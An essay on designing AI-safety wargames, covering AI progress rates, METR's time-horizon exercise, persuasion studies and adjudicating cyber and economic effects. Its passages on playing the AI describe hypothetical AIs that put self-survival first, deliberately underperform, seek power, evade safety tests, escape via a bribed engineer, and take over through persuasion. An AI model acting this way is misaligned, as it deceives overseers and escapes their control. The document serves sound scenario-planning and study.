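In *The Endgame*, the game for about 40 people, a team playing OpenAI could simply announce a new model. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* instead proposes making players spend chip-making capacity, infrastructure, computing power, talent and money. Each new model would earn its company money but might turn out to be dangerous. Research would have diminishing returns, while the AI's power would grow faster and faster as it improved.

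Designers who write a rule for how fast the AI improves have to decide whether each advance speeds up research more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose the first advance takes six months and every advance makes research 50% faster. If each new advance also takes 30% more work than the last, the time between advances shrinks, and the first four take about 20 months. If each takes 70% more work, the time between advances grows, and the first four take about 29 months.

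If each advance takes 30% more work than the last, the waits shrink so quickly that the formula produces an unlimited number of advances within 45 months, which never happens at 70%. These figures are invented, but a real game needs figures like them, and researchers disagree about the true ones. Under an investment rule, players therefore choose how hard to race, but the designer has already determined whether racing leads to an explosion.

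### Leaving the pace to chance

A designer who doesn't trust any forecast can set the pace at random, for example by rolling a die each turn and giving the AI a breakthrough on a 5 or 6. Players then wait three turns on average for a breakthrough, but 9% of six-turn games have none.

Designers can also secretly draw one pace before the game and keep it throughout, much like drawing one expert for a whole run. This suits uncertainty about how hard AI research is, and it stops players who have read *AI 2027* from planning around a date they already know. However, if one group reaches a deal and another goes to war, the reason may just be that the first drew a slower pace and had more time to talk.

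Many games combine the rules. Intelligence Rising uses both investment and dice. In a game made for the Contrary Research Retreat, the calendar is fixed, but an AI game master decides what happens in each round from the players' actions. The game master's instructions describe six rounds of about six months each, covering mid-2026 to mid-2028. Six such rounds would take three years, not two, so the game master has to choose between rounds of about six months and rounds of four.

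### METR's game with a 200-hour AI

METR avoided the question of pace in its game by starting with an AI that it expected to exist in 12 to 18 months. It published an account of the game, *We spent 2 hours working in the future*, on 19 March 2026.

The game described the AI by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI is predicted to complete at a given success rate. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert 12 hours, though the AI may need only minutes.

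Thomas Kwa was the game master. A manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities at work, but pretended to have AI with a 200-hour horizon. Everyone outside METR still had the real AI of February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

Each 15-minute turn covered half a working day. The players met for five minutes, then spent ten minutes filling in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their AI agents did each hour. They played four turns, or two simulated days. The agents could also work overnight.

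For tasks with easily checked results, Kwa gave the AI a 50% chance of success on a 200-hour task and an 80% chance on a 40-hour task. He judged a task's length by how long similar work had taken METR's staff. If the results were hard to check, he decided how well the AI had done.

An earlier version used a more rigid method, in which each task's messiness was scored from 0 to 5 and a roll determined success. This was too slow for three players who took at least 16 actions each, and the scores were subjective anyway.

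Most people estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with the AI of February 2026. Kwa used the lower figure to suggest a formula. The imagined AI had about 17 times the horizon of the real one, and 17 to the power 0.39 is about 3, so:

speed-up ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

Under this formula, each doubling of the horizon makes the team 31% faster, and a tenfold increase makes it about two and a half times as fast. These figures depend heavily on the players' estimate of the speed-up. If the real speed-up was five times, the exponent would be 0.57, and each doubling would make the team 48% faster.

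Kwa cautions against putting too much weight on the number. He thinks the players may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done, and that other teams would get different results. The AI also did none of the work, so the players were estimating the value of results that nobody had produced. One comparison also can't establish the shape of a curve, since a speed-up that rises to three and then stops would fit the game equally well.

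Kwa was more interested in what slowed the players down. When agents carried out ideas almost immediately, people spent their time understanding results, checking work and deciding what to do next. He sketched a future project that would take 42 days but include only about eight hours of agents' work. Most of the rest would be spent on experiments, human contractors and reviews. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could shorten some of these waits by predicting what reviewers would say.

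Some of the delays come from the game's premise, because METR's outside reviewers and contractors had no better AI than before. A country with a 200-hour AI might spread it more widely. Kwa has suggested a version of the game about AI research, and its results could inform forecasts of how fast AI will improve. Designers might then use those forecasts to set the pace of other games, as they already have with *AI 2027*.

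### What one more year is worth

A designer can also use time horizons to set the pace of a longer game. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every *d* days, after *t* days it is 12 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. The table shows the horizon after one year and the speed-up from Kwa's formula.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon after a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 206 hours | 3.0 times |
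| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 83 hours | 2.1 times |
| 207 days | Roughly METR's older estimate of seven months | 41 hours | 1.6 times |

The two shorter doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, gives the older seven-month figure and estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would raise 12 hours to 120 in a year. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* described METR's earlier trend as a doubling every four months, which would raise 12 hours to 96 in a year.

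METR expects a 200-hour AI in 12 to 18 months. That implies a doubling every 90 to 135 days, which is close to the two shorter figures in the table.

The choice of rate makes a fivefold difference to the horizon after one year, but less than a twofold difference to the speed-up. A designer who cares about the pace of research therefore needs only a rough estimate of the horizon, if Kwa's formula is roughly right. The choice matters more over longer turns. After a two-year turn, which Intelligence Rising allows, the horizon would be about 3,500 hours at the fastest rate and 138 hours at the slowest.

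Fast progress also makes games out of date. Kwa wanted to run a version with a 50-hour AI, provided it didn't become obsolete first. At the fastest rate, real systems would go from 12 hours to 50 in about six months. Axios reported in 2025 that the makers of Intelligence Rising were also struggling to keep up with AI.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Nobody can easily check which doubling time is right any more. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he thinks horizon growth is speeding up, as *AI 2027* predicted, but that it is hard to tell because METR's benchmark has saturated.

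A benchmark saturates when models succeed at nearly all of its tasks. Researchers then have to extend a curve beyond the longest tasks to guess the task length at which models would fail half the time. Measuring a 200-hour horizon properly would require tasks that take an expert five working weeks, and timing several people on each would be slow and expensive.

METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but the times humans need for the long tasks are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the difficulty by calling the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

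Treating every doubling as an equal step has another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made much of this easier progress in 2023 and 2024, so trends that include those years may overestimate how fast AI will improve next.

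### From a time horizon to an attack

Even an accurate time horizon wouldn't tell an umpire whether the laggard can disable the leader's training cluster. Suppose an expert hacker would need 1,000 hours for the attack, and the laggard has METR's imagined 200-hour AI. The umpire could reasonably get any of these answers:

- A logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for such data, drawn through METR's 50% and 80% points gives a 1,000-hour task a 20% chance.
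- If the attack consists of five 200-hour stages that must all succeed, the chance is 0.5 to the power 5, or 3%.
- If the AI can retry each failed stage once without anyone noticing, each stage has a 75% chance and the attack has a 24% chance.

The time horizon is the same in all three cases. The umpire's answer depends on how the stages fit together and how well the defenders watch their network.

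METR's tasks also differ from an attack on a real opponent. Most of the older ones have results that a computer can check, and nobody is trying to make the AI fail. In the November update, models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Planning a covert operation probably needs more judgement than an ordinary coding task.

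In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. An umpire who uses METR's trend for messy work may therefore make the AI too powerful.

Even for ordinary office work, Kwa had to specify how fast the AI worked, whether METR could afford to run it at that speed, and how well it wrote, as well as its time horizon. An umpire in a strategic game would also have to specify how many copies each state can run. If the attack succeeds, the length of the outage depends on spare parts and repair crews, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

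### The gap between leader and laggard

In a contest between two states, each side's AI also has to be judged against the other's. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. The faster AI improves, the more a gap of that length is worth. If the leader has a 200-hour AI and the laggard is seven months behind, their horizons compare like this:

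| Doubling time | Laggard's horizon | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 38 hours | 5.3 times |
| 131 days | 65 hours | 3.1 times |
| 207 days | 98 hours | 2.0 times |

A designer who makes the AI improve faster but keeps the gap at seven months therefore also weakens the side that is behind. To test the effect of speed alone, the designer would have to shorten the gap as well. In the AI Futures exercise, the theft at the start removes much of the gap because it gives China the same superhuman coder, though China may have fewer chips to run it on.

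The designer must also decide whether the laggard's progress depends on the leader's. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If the two sides progress independently, a leader with a seven-month lead loses it by pausing for seven months. If Kokotajlo is right, the leader could pause for longer and still be ahead.

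A company's lead over its rivals can be shorter than one turn of the game. *AI 2027* imagined its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project later estimated the real lead among the top American companies at no more than two months. In a game with three-month rounds, a rival two months behind would catch up before the leader's next turn. A designer would need monthly turns or a rule that lets the leader act first for such a lead to have any effect.

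## How can a person play an AI smarter than anyone in the room?

If AI keeps improving during a game, it will eventually plan better than anyone playing, but someone still has to decide what it does. When a person plays the AI as a character, its plans can be no better than that person's. Nobody has to be that clever if the AI is only a tool for the other players, but then it has no aims of its own, so the game can't show what happens when an AI's aims conflict with its owners'.

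In the attack on the training cluster, an AI with its own goals might defend the cluster, let the attackers in and escape in the confusion, or offer the laggard a deal. The AI on the automated intrusion card could do none of this, because it gave its owner two dice and did whatever it was told.

### Who plays the AI?

The simplest choice is to have no AI player. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, for example, the rogue agents act only when the script moves on.

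A wargame about animal welfare, held in Warsaw in September 2025, introduced AGI as an announcement after the second round. Vegan employees of an AI company had gone on strike over the use of its technology in farming. AGI made them replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. Players could learn something about workers' bargaining power from this, but the AI couldn't take the strikers' side because it existed only as an announcement.

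The umpire can play the AI instead. An umpire reads everyone's secret orders, and so knows roughly what an AI would know if it had broken into everyone's email. But the umpire then both chooses the AI's moves and rules on whether they work, so the other players can't tell whether a move succeeded because the plan was brilliant or because the ruling was generous. *The Treacherous Turn*, a tabletop role-playing game, avoids this by having the players together act as one misaligned AI (one with aims its makers didn't intend), while the game master controls the humans who oppose it.

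If a participant plays the AI, at least one person is thinking about its interests throughout, but the organisers have to explain clearly what that person is playing. Three people played "The AI" in *The Endgame*, and *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* reports that some playtesters weren't sure whether this meant a superintelligence or people misusing powerful models. The designer suggests that AI players could start as spectators and gain powers as companies release better models, probably without the other players knowing how far those powers go.

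A language model can also play the AGI, as GPT-4 did in a matrix game about an escaped AGI. When ChatGPT played Russia, Wolfe found it weak at imitating leaders' psychology and volatile decisions. That may matter less for an AI character, which needn't behave like a human leader. But even a model that plays coherently may not plan better than everyone else in the room, and one trained to avoid harm might play a ruthless AI too gently.

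### Rolling dice for the AI's values

The AI Futures Project has a participant play the AI. When Adler did, the other roles included a president, a chief of staff and a man who represented the entire AI safety field. Adler was first told to roll dice for the AI's values, because the project's team and many researchers, including him, believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

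Thomas Kwa, who ran METR's game, has played the AI Futures exercise twice. In the second game, the player in charge of the AI drew the AI's goals from a set that included aligned goals (those its makers intended), misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The AI sought power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. Intelligence Rising, which uses a single roll to decide whether a system is safe, couldn't have produced that failure.

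One of this AI's goals was to follow its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. The players used OpenAI's real specification. The AI put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, second. So when a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the prompt.

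Players of the exercise have described other surprises that came from the AI's aims:

- In one run, all the AIs were misaligned but refused to build more powerful successors, because they didn't expect to be able to control them.
- In another, the American AI stopped improving AI until the companies put people it trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.
- An aligned AI in a third run told its owners that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and assumed it was misaligned, but its player said afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

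None of these moves required superhuman intelligence. A person only had to take the AI's aims seriously and ask what would follow from them. The moves may still be unrealistic. An AI that refuses to build its successor might expect another company's AI to build one anyway, so it would face the same pressure to race that people do.

Rolling dice for the AI's values stops the player from choosing convenient ones, but the designers still decide which values each roll can give. If two faces out of six give an aligned AI, a designer who runs the game four times has a 20% chance of never seeing one. One participant thought their run was unrealistic because it started with an optimistic mix of values.

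The dice also can't make the player any cleverer. Adler wrote that his plans were "probably all worse" than a real superintelligence's.

### How many AIs does one player represent?

The AI's player usually represents many copies of the AI. A company might run thousands or millions of them, and they won't necessarily agree. In Kwa's second game, the AI's player often had AIs with different system prompts conflict with each other.

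After Kwa described the game online, a commenter argued that it still had too few factions. The commenter expected an AI's prompt and surrounding software to supply many of its goals, while its training and specification mostly set limits. On this view, the same model could have thousands or millions of separate goals, far more than one to four factions could represent.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same prompt. They made up 20% of the game's AI population at first and slightly over 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to model one to four factions, plus many minor AIs that can cause trouble and shout warnings but have little power.

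Kwa added that the balance had changed during play. While a company kept the best model to itself, one AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, the public had equally good AIs. They didn't change the outcome, but he thought they could have if development had paused.

The warnings that Kokotajlo mentions could matter a lot, and a designer who combines all the small AI factions into one makes them less likely. Suppose the AIs are planning a coup, and each faction has an independent 10% chance of telling the humans. The humans would find out 10% of the time with one faction, 34% with four and 88% with 20. Factions that use the same model probably wouldn't decide independently, so the real increase would be smaller, and people might ignore a warning from a minor AI.

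One player also can't do as much in a turn as a million copies of an AI could. A reader of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, which would give it far more ideas and attention than any human team. A crowd would probably notice more opportunities than one person, though its members might argue with each other more than copies of one model would.

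### Making the player cleverer

Game rules can imitate some of the advantages of a superior mind. One proposal for a role-playing game about an AI takeover lets the AI's players stop the clock and talk for as long as they like, to represent an AI that thinks much faster than people. Each time the AI improves itself, the players get a token that lets them undo their last action, as if the AI had foreseen that it would fail and never tried it.

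If a plan has a 40% chance of success and each attempt is independent, one undo token raises the chance to 64%, two to 78% and three to 87%. But tokens only help with plans that the players have thought of, so they won't help players find the best way out of a guarded data centre if it never occurs to them.

The same proposal describes a version of the video game StarCraft in which building a supercomputer brings in a more skilled player, who may or may not be on the builder's side. The new player really would be better, because StarCraft has fixed rules and enough matches to rank its players, but nobody has ranked people by their skill at playing an AGI.

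### Leaving the method to the umpire

The usual solution is for the player to state an aim and the umpire to assume that the AI finds a better method than the player could describe. METR's game came close to this, although its AI was a tool with no aims of its own. In Kwa's account, Tom Cunningham spent his time writing down what he wanted and giving feedback on the results. He imagined just asking for a report that was readable, comprehensive, quantitative and verifiable.

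A reader objected that letting Kwa rule on tasks with hard-to-check results was a major assumption. In the reader's experience, Anthropic's Opus often made poor decisions when given only high-level feedback on experiments. These didn't show in the final output, and fixing them used up much of the time saved. Kwa at least knew how long similar work had taken METR's staff, while an umpire ruling on a superintelligence has no such records.

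Suppose the person playing the AI wants to spend this turn getting a copy of it running somewhere its company can't reach. The player's only idea is to bribe an engineer, and an umpire judging that plan as described would give it a 15% chance. One umpire might decide that a superintelligence would find a far better way and raise the chance to 90%. Another might think that even a superintelligence would struggle to move a file as large as the AI over a closely watched network, and raise it only to 30%. The AI is then three times as likely to escape under the first umpire, even though the player made the same move.

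The umpire is now deciding how much a superior mind can achieve, which the AI's player was supposed to help explore. The player still decides what the AI wants, but if the umpire believes that enough intelligence can overcome almost any obstacle, the AI will usually get it.

The human players also can't defend against a method that nobody has described. If the company's player cuts the data centre off from outside networks, the umpire can reply that the AI saw this coming, and can give the same answer to any other precaution. A designer could require the umpire to write down the AI's method, and what would stop it, before reading the defenders' orders. That would be fairer, but it would limit the AI to plans that a human umpire could think of.

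### Persuading the president

Persuasion matters especially because an AI that can talk people into things may not need weapons or factories. Kwa reports that an AI can effectively take over the world by persuasion early in the AI Futures exercise, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Later on, everyone important needs AI advisers, and the AIs exploit any conflict between humans. An AI that follows its specification can also become dangerous if the people it influences rewrite the specification to reflect its values. But Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in these games.

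The umpire can let the AI's player try to convince the president's player in conversation, but then the result depends on how persuasive one human is. If the umpire instead rules that the president is convinced, the president's player loses a decision that the organizers wanted to observe. As a compromise, the umpire can change what the president's player knows, for example by having the AI write the briefing, and leave the decision to that player.

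*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on how persuasive real systems are. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI shifted them.

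| Human persuaders | Average shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21.

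AI can already out-persuade experts in text conversations, so a designer can include that ability without imagining a superintelligence. But the advantage seems to come mainly from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An umpire could reasonably give an AI a bonus for written advice and a smaller one, or none, for a short phone call, although the study didn't test speech.

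The AI's effect on people's attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

This doesn't settle how persuasive an AI adviser would be, because a president might talk to one every day. Suppose an AI makes the same case once a month, and the 12.9-point effect of a conversation shrinks at a steady rate to 1.9 points after ten months. If each conversation adds another 12.9 points, the total shift after six would be about 51 points. If each one only restores what has faded, the shift never exceeds 12.9. An umpire can't tell from the study which assumption is closer, but an official who starts at 30 out of 100 would end up strongly in favour under the first and still opposed under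 the second.

The participants were also online volunteers giving opinions on public policy. A president deciding whether to let an AI run military networks would have staff, rivals and much more to lose. The AI also might not get to make its case, since even a very persuasive AI has to reach its target, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

The number of factions matters here too, because leaders may all hear the same case if one company's AI advises every government, but may also hear the other side if rival AIs advise them. Each conversation in the study had only one persuader, so an umpire has to guess how much of the AI's effect would remain if an equally capable AI argued back.

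## How are the effects of cyber, economic and military uses decided?

An AI that could talk any president round has no effect on a president it never reaches, and the same goes for hacking, inventing and fighting. A capability is what a system can do in the right conditions. An effect is a change in the game, such as a training cluster that stays offline for three months. To get from one to the other, an umpire has to answer six questions:

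| Link | Question | In the attack on the training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the system reach its target? | Does the AI get into the network that controls the cooling plant? |
| Performance | Does it work once it is there? | Can it stop the pumps without triggering a safety system? |
| Scale | How much of the target does it affect? | Does one hall of chips overheat, or all of them? |
| Response | What does the opponent do about it? | Do engineers take manual control or move the training elsewhere? |
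| Duration | How long does the effect last? | Is the cluster offline for two weeks or nine months? |
| Attribution | Who finds out who did it, and when? | Does the leader blame the laggard, its own staff or a faulty valve? |

Attribution mostly affects the consequences the attacker faces afterwards, and the other five links determine what it gains. If an expert gives the laggard an 80% chance of success at each of those five, success is likely at any one link, but the chance of succeeding at all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

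That calculation is right only if each 80% is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. The expert may instead be averaging over AIs of very different strength. Suppose the laggard's AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance at every step, or weak, with a 65% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but a strong AI completes the chain 77% of the time and a weak one 12%, for an average of 44%.

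One step can also make another less likely to succeed. To disable ten data centres at once, the laggard has to prepare inside ten networks. If each network's defenders have a 10% chance of noticing and raising the alarm, there is a 65% chance that at least one group will.

An umpire can make almost any plan look hopeless by cutting it into enough steps, since ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all working. A capable attacker will have a second route, and two independent routes with a 33% chance each give a 55% chance that at least one works. So the umpire should ask for the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones worked, then ask what the attacker would try if that step failed.

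### Cyber weapons that are secret and don't last

Designers of cyber wargames had to rule on the effects of weapons without reliable data long before anyone played games about AGI. In the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021), Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter explain that security companies, government agencies and hackers each hold part of the evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves. No agreed table lists what a piece of malware does, so a white cell may have to make up figures on the spot. Kollars and Schechter advise designers to admit this and show players how they reach their rulings.

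Classification also stops designers from using experts in universities, business and the gaming community, according to INFORMS (2018). Curry (2026) says in *Playing the Future* that security specialists usually know whether a type of attack is possible, and that the secret is whether a particular state has it ready. A designer can therefore write a realistic card without classified information. This helps less with AGI, because nobody knows which attacks it would make possible.

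Curry describes two ways to represent cyber weapons. In the Rapid Campaign Analysis Tool, which the British military uses, each side has a number of cyber points. Reconnaissance costs one and disabling an air-defence radar costs three. Curry thinks this teaches players little about how complicated cyber conflict is, and prefers cards that state, among other things:

- the political or legal conditions for using the weapon;
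- how it reaches the target and what it is meant to do there;
- how likely the defenders are to detect it, and whether it would survive their response;
- how long it stays usable;
- whether it could harm bystanders or provoke more retaliation than intended;
- which real attacks it resembles.

These entries cover most of the chain, although scale has no entry of its own. The precedent is especially useful for an AGI game because it shows players what is based on evidence and what the designer guessed.

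Curry compares an attacker's cyber weapons to a hand of cards that loses value once a war starts. Defenders change passwords, fix flaws and find malware that was already in place, while the attacker is slow to develop new weapons. Suppose the laggard starts with five ways into the leader's networks, loses 20% of them each month and finds one new one, so that it keeps about five. If the leader's AI raises the monthly loss to 50%, the laggard's supply falls towards two. If the laggard's AI then finds four a month instead of one, its supply rises towards eight, even with the 50% loss. Curry found that players were too optimistic about how quickly they could make new cyber weapons during a war, but that finding is about human hackers, and the speed of making these weapons may be the first thing AGI changes.

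The rule that attackers should play their cards early has exceptions. In June 2025 Israel began airstrikes on Iran and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), appeared to wait nearly a week before launching a major cyberattack. An umpire should probably let players hold a weapon back and roll to see whether it still works.

The umpire also has to keep the weapons hidden. *Cyber Maneuver, Operations, and Combat* (Dodson and Bradley, 2022) describes a game that gives each side only limited information, while the organisers hold capability values for both sides' units and networks. In a 2025 game described by Curry, North Korea's players hinted that they could do little more than flood networks with traffic, then told the facilitators to activate malware hidden in South Korean and Japanese military servers. The facilitators gave North Korea a bonus on its combat rolls until the other side had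 cleaned its computers. The defenders could have found the malware earlier with a successful search, but they hadn't looked. This is a good model for a ruling on AI because the attack's benefit was limited and the defenders could prevent or end it.

### Players who believe the card

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), nobody decided whether the players' plans worked, which let the researchers compare the teams directly. The game had 115 teams, with 580 players in all, act as a cabinet in two crises with a nuclear-armed neighbour and write a plan. Some teams got a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. The handout gave it "a high probability of success" but left open how long its effect, or the access it relied on, would last.

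In the more intense crisis, 82% of the teams that had only the weapon used it, as did 92% of the teams that also knew their own command system was vulnerable. Slightly over 30% of the teams without the weapon still included one in their plans.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than they thought likely, so that if it had no effect on players' decisions, they could conclude that a weaker one wouldn't either. Their results therefore show how people use a weapon they trust. If an AGI card lists a high probability of success, players may be just as eager to use it, whatever the true odds. Only teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, so a card's wording can affect much more than the cyberattack.

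Officials in earlier games behaved differently. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* examined six large games held at the Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, often because they feared escalation. None of the "blue" teams retaliated for a cyberattack, even though the organisers told them who was responsible. The later players were a much more varied group, and their weapon came with a written promise that it would work. Either difference could explain the change, so an umpire shouldn't treat restraint as a fixed feature of cyber conflict.

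Other games support some restraint. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) concludes from surveys and simulations that cyber operations usually give states a way to respond without military force. In Booth and Reddie's *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026), players chose an action, heard any threats against it and then decided whether to go ahead. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a cyberattack as a conventional one, but players made fewer threats when they faced a cyberattack.

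However, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding and Dickson) reports that American policymakers who played games about a deadly attack had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Because the evidence is mixed, the umpire would do better to rule only on the technical response, such as how fast engineers restore the cluster, and leave retaliation to the players.

### What real attacks can anchor

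Real cyberattacks give an umpire some idea of how far a working weapon can fall short of a lasting effect. Curry describes the first two attacks below, and AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes the third.

| Attack | What it did | What limited it, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Syrian air defences, 2007 | Radars reportedly went dark during an airstrike | A routine software update could have removed the hidden switch |
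| Russia on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | About 230,000 people lost power for several hours | Wrong network addresses in the malware prevented worse damage |
| Russia on the satellite company Viasat, 2022 | Thousands of modems stopped working permanently | Ukraine's forces used satellites mainly as a backup for wired links |

The attackers got in every time, but the scale, the duration and the victim's dependence on the system varied. The National Interest's *Digital Storm?* counts 75% more Russian cyber operations after the invasion of Ukraine than before, while their average severity fell from 3.18 to 2.45 on a ten-point scale. These figures don't measure Russia's capability alone. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* attributes the absence of an all-out cyberwar partly to Ukraine's determination and partly to Russia's preference for misinformation.

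People planned those attacks. Evidence about AI attackers is newer and mostly concerns access and performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a real one. An umpire can reasonably use this evidence to raise the odds that the laggard's AI gets into an ordinary company's network. But a simulated network can't show how long a real one would stay down, or what its owners would do by telephone and by hand in the meantime.

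Disabling a state's defences is a much bigger step. An attacker would have to reach equipment it may never have seen, on networks that may have no outside connection, and make all of it fail on the chosen day. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the structure of a network largely determines whether an attack is feasible and how far its effects spread.

An umpire who knows only how good an AI is can't tell how likely its cyberattack is to succeed, because that also depends on the target. Suppose the leader's AI has a 50% chance of disabling any one command centre. If the laggard runs everything through a single centre, the leader has a 50% chance of cutting off its forces. If the laggard has ten centres and needs any three, the leader must disable at least eight, and its chance falls to about 5%, assuming the centres fail independently. If all ten run the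 same software, one flaw might expose them all, and the chance could rise towards 50%.

### Does AGI make an economy explode?

Economic rulings vary even more than cyber rulings. Suppose the leading country puts AGI to work throughout its economy. One umpire might rule that output grows by 30% a year, while another might expect firms to adopt AGI slowly and rule 3%.

| Time since the start | Output at 3% a year | Output at 30% a year |
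|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.06 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 years | 1.13 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 years | 1.27 times | 8.2 times |

In a game with two-year turns, the leader's economy would nearly triple in two turns under the first umpire, and the leader could outspend the laggard on almost everything. Under the second umpire, the players would hardly notice the economic effect.

Economists have published arguments for both. Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year and considered such growth plausible this century. If AI can do the work of people, an economy can spend its output on more AI workers, who produce more output and ideas, allowing it to add still more workers. Human populations can't grow that way because people take decades to raise.

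In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it would affect by the average cost saving. He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist about 4.6% of tasks and cut their costs by about 14.4%, which gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. His inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s, so an umpire can't simply apply his result to AGI. The method is still useful because players can see both numbers and argue about them.

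*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, takes a position between the two. AI could speed growth up enormously, but essential tasks that are hard to improve may hold it back. Suppose AI does 80% of a project's work 100 times faster, while the other 20% still takes people as long as before. The whole project goes only 4.8 times faster. If AI does 99% of the work at that speed, the project goes about 50 times faster. Two umpires could therefore agree that AGI does "nearly everything" and still differ tenfold about the result.

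In METR's game, the time people needed to check results limited the gain from an AI with a 200-hour time horizon. Similarly, a software team that writes twice as much code doesn't necessarily release twice as many useful products, so an umpire should count finished products rather than lines of code.

The economic effect also depends on how many firms adopt AGI. If AGI doubles the output of every firm that uses it, and a fifth of equally large firms adopt it during a turn, total output rises by only 20%. Some industries adopt technology much faster than others. Kollars and Schechter saw American financial firms take up cloud computing so quickly that the Naval War College had to represent the sector differently in 2019 than in 2017. A hospital or a power company might need new equipment, new rules and a regulator's permission, so its adoption of AGI would more closely resemble the spread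 of electricity, to which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI.

An umpire could combine the two views by having software and finance grow quickly and the rest of the economy grow slowly at first. The effect also depends on the opponent, which may copy the AI, buy its services through another country or block the leader's exports. A richer leader doesn't get a larger navy in the same turn, because shipyards, trained crews and electricity supplies take time to develop, unless the umpire rules that AGI speeds those up too.

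### When missiles hit the data centres

Burns and colleagues report that adjudicators at the Naval War College forum agreed that physical strikes are relatively easy to rule on, while the effects of surveillance and of blinding an enemy's surveillance are not. An umpire can estimate how many missiles will reach a data centre using their range and accuracy and the air defences around it. It is also usually easier to identify who carried out a physical attack than a cyberattack. It is harder to judge how losing the data centre would affect a contest over AI.

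In one run of the AI Futures exercise, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new AI chips, far more important, even though its factories were making no more chips than before.

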